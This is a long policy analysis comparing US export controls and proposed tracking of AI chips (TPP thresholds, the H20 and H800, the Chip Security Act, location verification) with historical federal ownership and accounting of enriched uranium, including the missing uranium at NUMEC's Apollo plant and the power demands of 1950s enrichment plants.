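Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with advanced manufacturing methods. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other devices, which matters when thousands of chips train one model. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a commentary on the January 2026 export rule, higher memory bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

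The following figures come from manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, data center | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia H20, data center, made for China | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, gaming card | 330.3 × 16 | 5,285 | 8.7 |
| Nvidia H200, data center | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| Nvidia B200, data center | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | Over 20 |

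By TPP alone, a gaming card from 2022 outranks the leading data-center chip of 2020.

### Chips designed to fall below the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new export category, 3A090, for high-performance chips. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on what the Bureau later called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other devices. The A100 met both conditions. Exporters needed a licence to send such chips to China, and the Bureau presumed it would refuse most applications.

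Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 with its main link to other chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 and needed no licence. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The slower links made large clusters less efficient, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained one of its best-known models on 2,048 H800s.

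A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test and controlled any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. With that threshold alone, a manufacturer could have divided an H100, which has the same TPP as an H200, into four chips of about 3,960 each and sold them as a set. Dividing a chip leaves its performance density unchanged, so the Bureau also controlled chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

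A second group covered chips of moderate speed and density. Exporters could sell these to China under a licence exception if they notified the government first and it did not object. The minimum TPP for this group was 2,400 for most densities, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both groups. It disabled most of the H100 processor's calculating capacity without changing the silicon area, which reduced TPP to 2,368 and density to 2.9. But the H20's memory bandwidth was about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so the H20 was better than the restricted H100 for some inference work.

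In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for unsold stock and orders it had already placed. By the summer, officials had agreed to grant licences. On December 8, 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

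### The rule in late 2026

The October 2023 thresholds still determine which chips are in the category. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a higher threshold for sales to China. It reviews license applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets the other conditions. It presumes it will refuse applications for chips that reach either limit.

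Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says these limits correspond roughly to the H200 and the MI325X. The match is very close for AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,800 according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The limits seem to describe two products that officials had already decided to allow, since there is no obvious reason why a chip with a TPP of 21,000 would be much more dangerous than one with 20,800.

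The Bureau tried to prevent another chip like the H20. It counts a processor's data traffic with every memory chip, whether or not the memory is in the same package, unless that traffic already counts toward interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot bring the total to zero by moving memory out of the package. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must also test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the product's specifications since its launch.

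In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. According to the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the other requirement it added that month, for data centers serving Chinese companies, does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. So the rules can treat two identical chips differently depending on what their operators do with them.

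### Hard cases

The isotope definition covered even small amounts of enriched uranium, so a thousand one-gram samples in a thousand laboratories were all federal property. Chips below a performance threshold would remain outside the definition no matter how many there were, because the threshold applies to each chip separately. A thousand H20s have a combined TPP of about 2.37 million, equal to that of 150 H200s, yet none of them crosses the 2023 thresholds.

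The export rules have sometimes counted the combined performance of several machines. A 2001 version of the control list, preserved on cr.yp.to, applied a limit to electronic assemblies whose processors could together exceed it. In 2022 the Bureau defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations per second) on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 65 feet square and 10 feet high. An operator could avoid that label by spreading the same machines over a larger building.

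The November 2026 rule instead adds up TPP across linked data centers, wherever they are. But Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies only to chips already in the controlled category. A data center with only chips below the individual thresholds would fall outside it, however many it held. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues more generally that chip controls depend on stopping buyers from combining weaker chips but provide no means of doing so.

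Gaming cards raise the opposite difficulty, because a threshold low enough to cover useful AI hardware also covers consumer products. In 2023 the Bureau exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeded that limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The new card's performance density would have put it in the strictest group if Nvidia had sold it for data centers.

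The exemption depends more on how a chip is marketed than on its physical properties. Nvidia uses the same processor design in the RTX 4090, in a workstation card for engineers and film studios, and in the L40S, a data-center card. In 2023 Chinese workshops were already taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them to fit into servers. Uranium is different because its enrichment is a physical property, which repackaging cannot change.

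Any fixed performance threshold becomes less accurate with age. The A100 is still in the controlled category six years after its launch, although the B200 has seven times its TPP. The RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700. Something similar happened in 1999, when Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon, because its speed exceeded an export limit written for supercomputers. The government raised the limit within months.

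Whether a threshold should fall or rise over time depends on whether officials are worried about a fixed level of AI capability or about whoever is ahead. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, so a threshold meant to stop developers from reaching that level would have to fall to an eighth of its value in two years. But according to Ansari, the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold meant to single out those models would have to rise sixteenfold over the same period. These rates describe whole training runs, and a rule for single chips would not have to follow them exactly.

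### Whether title can follow a moving line

Changes to the threshold for an export licence are mostly a nuisance. Companies complained to the Bureau that the 2022 rule was too complex for all but a few specialists, and one said that the new rules affected tens of millions of separate items. The Bureau disagreed that the rule was too complex but simplified the chip calculation. When the Bureau changes a threshold, an exporter may need to submit a new application or may no longer need to apply, but it still owns the chips in either case.

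If the government owned every chip above the line, each change to the line would transfer property. Suppose Congress took title to all chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and later lowered the figure to 3,000. Anyone who owned an RTX 4080, a gaming card with a TPP of about 3,100, would lose title to it. The government would owe them compensation and would have to find them to pay it. A bank that had accepted a warehouse of these cards as security for a loan would lose its collateral.

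Raising the performance threshold causes a different problem. Suppose the government pays a company $300 million for 10,000 chips and leases them back, and two years later the chips are worth $180 million. If the threshold then rises above the chips' performance and the government's title lapses, the company gets $180 million worth of chips for free. If title does not lapse, the government keeps a growing stock of hardware that it no longer considers important.

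Congress provided for additions to the list of nuclear materials in 1946 and gave up automatic title in 1964, so American law can attach title to a class of goods and later release it. But Congress needed to release title only once, and additions were extremely rare. By contrast, officials changed the tests for chips or the treatment of particular models in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026.

The argument is therefore strong against title that changes whenever a regulator revises a number, but weaker against a threshold that applies only to new chips. Congress could take title to every chip that, when made, was at least half as fast as the fastest one on sale, and leave ownership unchanged after that. With the B200 as the benchmark, the threshold would be a TPP of 18,000. No gaming card would come close, and the threshold would rise as chips improved. But two identical chips made a year apart could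 have different owners, so inspectors would need reliable production dates.

The government has already scheduled changes to one chip limit. In January 2025 the Bureau told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips belonged in the controlled category. According to the Federal Register, they could overcome the presumption in three ways, one of which was for an approved packaging company to confirm that a finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raised this limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Companies could plan around those dates, though in November 2026 the Bureau narrowed their options depending on where the chip's designer was based.

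Indexing a threshold does not help if officials are measuring the wrong thing. The H20 fell below the TPP threshold but became a concern because of its memory. In 2006 the government replaced its method of rating computers, as the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) indicates. Automatically raising the old threshold each year would not have removed the need for that change. Designers would also have a stronger reason to keep chips below the threshold if their customers could not own chips above it.

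Defining the controlled chips by use would exclude those used by gamers and film studios, but use can change in minutes. A company might rank videos on its chips during the day and train a model on them at night. Under the November 2026 rule, an overseas operator that makes such a change may need a licence. A licensing rule can depend on use because the operator knows what it is doing and can apply. But a lender or later buyer could hardly tell who owned a chip if ownership depended on the software someone had run on it.

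Under the U.S. Code, regulators set criteria for licensing nuclear material according to its physical characteristics, quantity and intended use, but federal title before 1964 depended only on the isotopes. For chips, Congress could similarly take title to a broad class that it rarely changed, such as every data-center processor above a low, fixed total processing performance (TPP), and let regulators adjust finer distinctions through licences. The government would then own millions of chips of little importance, much as it once owned uranium enriched to only 0.8 percent uranium-235.

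## Keeping account of nuclear material and of AI chips

A laboratory could tell from the isotopes whether uranium belonged to the government, but checking whether a company still had all the uranium it had received required bookkeeping. In 1965 a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for some of its uranium 235, an amount large enough for several bombs.

### The material balance

A uranium plant keeps track of its material roughly as a shop keeps track of its stock. At the end of each period, the staff measure everything in the plant and compare the result with the records:

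material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Accountants also subtract losses they can identify, such as uranium in waste water. The answer should be zero for a shop that sells boxed goods, but it almost never is for a uranium plant, because workers dissolve, heat and grind the material, and some of it sticks to pipes, filters and rags. The instruments used to measure every figure in the equation are also slightly inaccurate.

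Suppose a large plant processes highly enriched uranium. It starts the year with 800 kilograms of uranium 235, receives 10,000, ships 9,900 and finds 860 at the end. The balance is 40 kilograms short. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium 235 in this form as roughly enough for a bomb.

Whether a 40-kilogram gap is alarming depends on how accurately the plant measures its material. The agency expects the balance at a good uranium fuel plant to have a standard error of about 0.3 percent of the material processed, which here would be 30 kilograms, more than a bomb's worth. With that error, the plant would show a gap of 40 kilograms or more about one year in eleven even if nothing had been stolen.

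Inspectors might set the alarm so that a plant with no missing material triggers it only 5 percent of the time. The threshold would be 1.645 times the standard deviation of 30 kilograms, or about 49 kilograms. If someone stole 25 kilograms during the year, the balance would cross that threshold about one time in five. A thief would have to take almost 100 kilograms, enough for four bombs, before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft.

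Random errors are the smaller part of the problem because they mostly cancel out. If the plant receives its uranium in 1,000 batches of 10 kilograms and each weighing is off by about 1 percent at random, the total is off by only about 3 kilograms. But if the scale reads 0.3 percent low on every outgoing batch, 30 kilograms will appear to be missing.

Taking inventory every month would help detect a sudden theft, since a loss of 25 kilograms, about a bomb's worth, would stand out against one month's throughput. A thief could still take 2 kilograms a month and have nearly that much after a year. Each inventory also interrupts production, so plants have a reason to put it off.

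### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, opened its Apollo plant in 1957. Its founder, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had worked on fuel for the Navy's first nuclear submarine. The company turned uranium hexafluoride into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel, and recovered uranium from scrap. The Commission owned all the enriched uranium in NUMEC's plant. The company leased some of it on the Commission's usual terms and held most under fixed-price contracts with the Commission or its contractors.

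In the spring of 1965, NUMEC was preparing to close out a large contract with the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, which was developing a nuclear rocket. About 6 percent of the uranium 235 NUMEC had received for the job was missing. That November the Commission sent a team to NUMEC's plant in Apollo to work out the uranium balance for its whole history. The Division of Nuclear Materials Management issued the team's report, *Control Over Enriched Uranium*, in April 1966.

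| From 1957 to October 31, 1965 | Uranium 235, kilograms |
|---|---|
| Received | 14,693 |
| Shipped | 13,993 |
| In the plant | 522 |
| Total loss | 178 |
| Loss the team could explain | 84.2 |
| Unaccounted for | 93.8 |

NUMEC had reported losses of only 149 kilograms. Most of the loss the team could explain had gone out with liquid waste, and another 16 kilograms had gone up the stacks. A 1963 fire in a storage vault accounted for about 3 kilograms. NUMEC had no records of the uranium that workers carried out on their shoes and clothes, so the team estimated that loss at 5 kilograms, based on experience at a federal plant in Oak Ridge.

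The team had to measure a lot of waste. The inventory had about 2,300 entries, many of them for sludge, ash and other residues. NUMEC's inventory from its processing lines left out another 704 used air filters, and the team estimated their contents from the gamma rays that uranium 235 emits. NUMEC had also dug up two pits of buried waste to look for uranium.

The unexplained 93.8 kilograms was 0.64 percent of everything the plant had received. If the standard error were 0.3 percent, as in the example above, a plant where no one had diverted uranium would rarely have so large a gap. But NUMEC's measurements were probably less accurate than that. The total also included uranium of every enrichment, so some of the missing material may have been useless for a bomb.

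NUMEC's books could not show when or where the uranium had gone, or whether it had been lost as waste or taken from the plant. The company usually recorded losses only when it closed a contract, and it then entered the figure its engineers had estimated when they bid for the work.

The team found no evidence of diversion, meaning theft or transfer to an unauthorized user, but could not rule it out. NUMEC kept its uranium locked up, except for what was being processed, and nobody had reported a missing container. Commission inspectors had spent months in the plant, watching the scrap work and talking to employees.

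The Commission's checks on exports were weaker. NUMEC had shipped enriched uranium abroad under 28 contracts, and the Commission relied on documents signed by the shipper and the receiver and on a review of the shipper's procedures, without checking the quantities itself. If a container held more uranium than was recorded in its papers, the difference would have appeared in the accounts as a loss at Apollo.

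NUMEC paid the Commission about $929,000 in a settlement. By the end of 1966, the company had reported losing a total of about 260 of the 21,750 kilograms it had received, according to the General Accounting Office (1967).

### The suspicion of diversion to Israel

In the 1960s Israel was secretly developing nuclear weapons using a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. Shapiro was a committed supporter of Israel, and NUMEC and the Israeli government jointly owned a company that worked on preserving food with radiation. In September 1968 four Israelis visited the Apollo plant. One was Rafi Eitan, a senior intelligence officer listed in the visit request as a chemist from the defense ministry.

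In 1976 CIA officials told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they believed the missing uranium had gone to Israel. Their evidence reportedly included traces of highly enriched uranium that the CIA had collected near Dimona, with an enrichment level matching that of material supplied to NUMEC. Israel had no known enrichment plant at the time. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen people loading containers of uranium onto a truck.

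Shapiro denied any diversion until his death in 2016, and prosecutors never charged anyone. Eitan visited three years after the Commission found the loss, so his visit shows a connection with Israeli intelligence but not how the uranium left. The employee spoke to the FBI fifteen years after the event.

The best evidence for an innocent explanation comes from the plant's later history. Between 1974 and 1976, when Babcock & Wilcox owned the plant and Shapiro was no longer involved, another 90 kilograms of uranium went missing. Regulators traced more than half of it to previously unrecorded causes, including uranium embedded in the floor and left in equipment. The plant could have lost a similar amount in the same way under Shapiro.

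Leaks through the floors of the Pennsylvania plant cannot explain enriched uranium at Dimona, however. If the accounts of the CIA's samples are accurate, the samples are the strongest evidence that uranium was diverted from some American source. But the federal plants that enriched the Pennsylvania plant's uranium also supplied other customers, and traces cannot be used to determine how much uranium arrived or who sent it.

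The government's delay also made the question harder to answer. The FBI did not begin a full investigation of diversion until 1976, and in a 1978 review the GAO criticized the agencies involved for failing to cooperate. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to clear Shapiro. It had found no document with specific evidence of diversion, but it could not conclude that no diversion had occurred. It is still unknown how much of the 94 kilograms left the plant or where it went.

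### Financial liability as a safeguard

Since 1955, the Commission had relied on financial liability and criminal penalties to protect licensees' uranium. According to the General Accounting Office, it considered adding special rules on accounting and physical security that year, but decided that companies would take enough care "as prudent businessmen".

This policy shaped how officials treated NUMEC's poor records. In 1961 the Commission told the company that it met the accountability requirements. A 1962 headquarters survey found that NUMEC had incomplete ledgers, could not tell which part of the plant was losing uranium, and had gone more than a year without a physical inventory. The Commission's New York office objected that headquarters was judging a private company by the standards for federal plants, and suggested using normal business standards instead. The auditors pointed out that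 no such standards existed for enriched uranium.

In April 1963, after a one-day visit, the Commission's Oak Ridge office called NUMEC's performance "very commendable". A year later the same office found that the company had more uranium than it was accountable for under some contracts, along with mislabeled containers and unreported internal accounts. Oak Ridge warned that it might stop supplying the company, but kept working with it. As late as January 1966, the Commission advised inspectors that if a company was liable for its losses, they might tolerate lapses there that they would not permit at a federal plant.

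In April 1966, the month of the Apollo report, the Commission told its inspectors to examine the causes of losses as well as the totals. It abandoned the policy in May, and stricter rules for licensees followed in 1967. The General Accounting Office thought the Commission should have acted sooner, for example by stationing inspectors at Apollo. The plant's problems persisted under the new approach, and in the spring of 1967 the Commission had to postpone its inventory check because about half of NUMEC's uranium was in scrap.

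A company that lost uranium owed only the uranium's commercial value. NUMEC's uranium at the end of 1966 was worth about $12 per gram of uranium 235. At that price, 25 kilograms would cost a company $300,000 to replace. A government that wanted a bomb could have paid many times as much, so a dishonest company could have sold it the uranium, paid for the loss, and kept a large profit.

The Commission owned the enriched uranium at both Oak Ridge and Apollo. At Oak Ridge, where it also controlled the plant and paid the operator's costs, it required a system that showed where in the plant losses were occurring. It required less at Apollo. Title gave the Commission a right to payment for the missing uranium but no information about where the uranium was.

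### Counting chips

AI chips are much easier to count than nuclear material. They come in whole numbers, they do not evaporate or stick to pipes, and each can carry its own serial number. If a data center receives 10,000 chips, ships 500 and can find only 9,499, instrument error cannot explain the difference, so either one chip is missing or someone has made a clerical mistake.

An inspector does not have to check every chip, either. Suppose 1 percent of the chips in a large register are missing. A chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being in place, so the chance that a sample of *n* chips contains no missing ones is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

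*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The inspector therefore needs to check 299 chips. The number is about the same whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, but it rises quickly if fewer chips are missing.

| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

In a register of a million chips, 1 percent is 10,000 chips, enough for a substantial training cluster. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers begins to apply at roughly 760 H100s. To notice the loss of that many chips from the register, an inspector would need to check about 3,900, which is still manageable. A single chip matters less than a few kilograms of uranium 235, so a chip inspector can tolerate missing small thefts.

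But the method works only if the inspector chooses the sample at random and checks it before anyone can borrow chips from elsewhere to fill the gaps. Chips being repaired need their own records, or they will look like stolen ones. Most importantly, a sample can only test chips that are on the register. If a company never registered 5,000 of its chips, an inspector could check every entry and find nothing wrong.

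A serial number on a label is also weak evidence of a chip's identity, because someone can copy the label. A better method is to put a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Someone who has copied only the label cannot produce the signature, because they don't have the key.

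Uranium is easier for inspectors to detect than AI chips because it emits gamma rays, which the team at Apollo used to measure the uranium inside a dirty filter. A chip in a crate emits nothing and looks like other electronics. It is also legal to own in most countries, so a customs officer who finds one has not necessarily found anything suspicious. In the 1960s, by contrast, a private person with a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium would have aroused suspicion.

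### What is known about smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He thought the chips were diverted after Nvidia sold them to computer manufacturers, which built them into systems for data centers and cloud companies (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When Senator Andy Kim asked about the customers who rent those systems, Huang answered that "obviously they're not my customers" and that identifying the final users was a real problem.

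In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. In March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

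The best-known investigation is of Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore that the Commerce Department began examining in 2024 on suspicion of routing Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. No charges were public at the start of December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

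Huang answered House members' questions about Megaspeed for eleven hours on December 1. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports two accounts of what followed. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

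Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range runs from enough chips for one modest cluster to enough for several of the largest clusters of that time. At Apollo, the Commission could at least calculate how much material was missing by subtracting one measured amount from another. No government has a register of AI chips that would allow the same calculation, so researchers have to rely on court filings, advertisements and interviews with traders.

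Better records would not help much if officials failed to act on them. Unnamed insiders said that chip-smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). The department says it handled the Megaspeed case "strictly by the book". The Commission's experience with NUMEC suggests that such failures can happen without bad faith. Commission inspectors found the same faults at NUMEC's Apollo plant year after year, and Commission managers kept accepting promises to fix them.

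### Checking where a chip is

A manufacturer can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers, because the signal has to travel both ways. Replies to several servers narrow the area.

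Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore but has moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A server in Singapore should get a reply from a local chip within a millisecond or two, but a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The company can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster. To cheat, it would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server, which is difficult, though a government might be able to do it.

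Network delays make the location estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light in fiber, 20 miles adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not two neighboring data centers, and the method doesn't show who is renting the chip.

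Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep checking in person that products are still at customers' sites.

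The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but the Colossus 2 data center alone contains several times that many. Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply or what happens to those that refuse. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The older H100s and H200s, which feature in the smuggling cases, would need inspections instead.

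Nvidia is acquiring some of the powers that the Commission once had over uranium. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that the company now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips to them, and that it can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia gets these rights by contract, so the law on who may own a chip doesn't have to change. But a company that profits from selling more chips then keeps the register, much as the Commission once left NUMEC to keep the main record of its own losses.

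### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passes to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the law passes.

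The department could choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals as the options. These differ greatly in strength, and a company's own statement that its chips are in place offers little protection, much like NUMEC's ledgers.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

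The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since ordered some of its customers to use a tracking tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. It is less certain that tracking would stop a determined smuggler.

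Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections when it should require random ones. Given enough warning, a company could bring in chips from another site and send them back afterwards. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection follows from how sampling works. An inspector can't rely on a sample if the company knows in advance which chips will be checked and when.

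Buyers abroad also worry about security. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could use them too. The committee's text requires a way to detect diversion but not a remote off switch. Still, any code that must respond to an outside server gives attackers another target, and a foreign government may not believe the code does only what the manufacturer claims.

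The risk to customers' privacy depends on what data a system collects. A timed reply reveals little more than a chip's identity and rough location. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the health of a customer's systems, and such data could show a competitor or a government how heavily a company is using its chips. Nvidia has released the tool as open-source software, so customers can at least inspect what it collects. Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might refuse it anyway. If they bought Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose the sale and the information.

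Tracking also burdens honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He was willing to use the tracking tool if it helped customers get their chips approved.

The bill covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not produce a complete register of AI chips. A company in Ohio could keep, move or resell its chips within the United States without telling anyone.

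## Electricity and capital in 1950s enrichment and in AI data centers

A company might keep its chips off a register, but it could hardly hide a large training cluster from its electric utility. Enrichment plants were just as hard to hide. In 1956 the American atomic energy program used almost 9 percent of the country's electricity, mostly to enrich uranium. Data centers now need power on a similar scale, and developers plan to build some of the largest on the sites of the old enrichment plants.

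### Why gaseous diffusion used so much power

Most of the work in a gaseous diffusion plant is pumping. About half the gas that reaches each barrier gets through, but at much lower pressure, so a compressor has to recompress it before the next stage. The other half goes back to an earlier stage. Compression heats the gas, so operators have to cool it.

The plant has to pump so much gas because each stage achieves so little. Where natural uranium enters, the gas moving up contains at most 0.003 percentage points more uranium 235 than the gas moving back. The most efficient arrangement uses only half that difference, or 0.0015 percentage points. A kilogram of uranium at 90 percent contains about 0.89 kilograms more uranium 235 than a kilogram of natural uranium does. To carry that extra amount upward, the compressors at this point must push through, for each kilogram of product,

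0.89 / 0.000015 ≈ 59,000 kilograms of uranium.

American diffusion plants used roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. A kilogram of 3 percent reactor fuel takes about 4.3 units, so enriching it required about 10,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as an average American home uses in a year.

Electricity made up 85 to 90 percent of a diffusion plant's operating cost, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study for the Energy Department. In 1983 the GAO put electricity at 45 percent, but that was its share of the whole enrichment program's operating budget.

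An AI data center spends far more on equipment than on power. Brookfield, an investment firm, plans a campus at Paducah, Kentucky, that would draw 1.8 million kilowatts. At full load and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $950 million a year. The project, including new power plants, will cost more than $100 billion. Even if everything lasted ten years, the equipment would cost about ten times as much per year as the electricity. Doubling the price of power would raise the yearly cost of this campus by less than a tenth, whereas it would have nearly doubled the cost of running a diffusion plant.

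### The expansion of 1950 to 1956

When the Korean War began in June 1950, all the Commission's diffusion plants were at Oak Ridge, and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb less than a year earlier. In August the National Security Council asked the Commission and the Defense Department what it would take to produce more fissionable material. The two agencies proposed doubling production capacity, starting with 1,000 more diffusion stages by November 1953, most of them away from Oak Ridge so that a single attack could not stop production. President Truman approved the plan on October 9.

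The Commission had already begun looking for a site. It searched only in an inland zone of the South and the lower Midwest that military planners considered safe from Soviet bombers. It wanted a place where utilities could supply 330,000 kilowatts at first and build capacity for another 750,000 to 1 million. It considered only government land, which its production director thought would save up to six months. On October 18, nine days after Truman's decision, the Commission chose a former TNT factory near Paducah.

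The Atomic Energy Commission had not yet decided who would supply power to the Paducah plant. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that served Oak Ridge, offered to build a new generating station. Commissioner Thomas Murray objected that a second enrichment site needed an independent source of electricity. The other commissioners accepted the TVA's offer over his dissent, but in May 1951 the Commission also signed a contract with Electric Energy, Inc., a company formed by five private utilities. According to a 1987 amendment to that contract (Electric Energy, Inc. and Department of Energy, *Modification No. 12*), the company was to supply 500 of the 1,000 megawatts that Paducah then needed.

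The hurry caused other problems. The Commission expected to have 12,000 construction workers at Paducah by October 1951, but a survey found only 600 rooms available nearby. Strikes over pay became so frequent that the Commission's chairman appealed to the unions in person.

In January 1952 Truman approved a further expansion. The commissioners wanted to get more out of their existing plants, but the military and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted more capacity. The Commission took longer to choose a site this time, and local politics largely decided the choice. Business and civic groups in Louisville opposed a plant there. In Cincinnati, construction unions demanded double pay for second-shift work, which the production director estimated would add $64 million to the cost. In August the Commission settled for its third choice, a site in Pike County, Ohio, near Portsmouth,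 where the unions were eager for the jobs.

The Commission was already thinking about how it might close the plant. It liked the Ohio Valley partly because local industry could use the electricity if the Commission stopped needing it, which would make canceling the power contracts cheaper. When a senator from North Dakota lobbied to have the plant built in his state, the commissioners replied that the state had no market for the surplus power.

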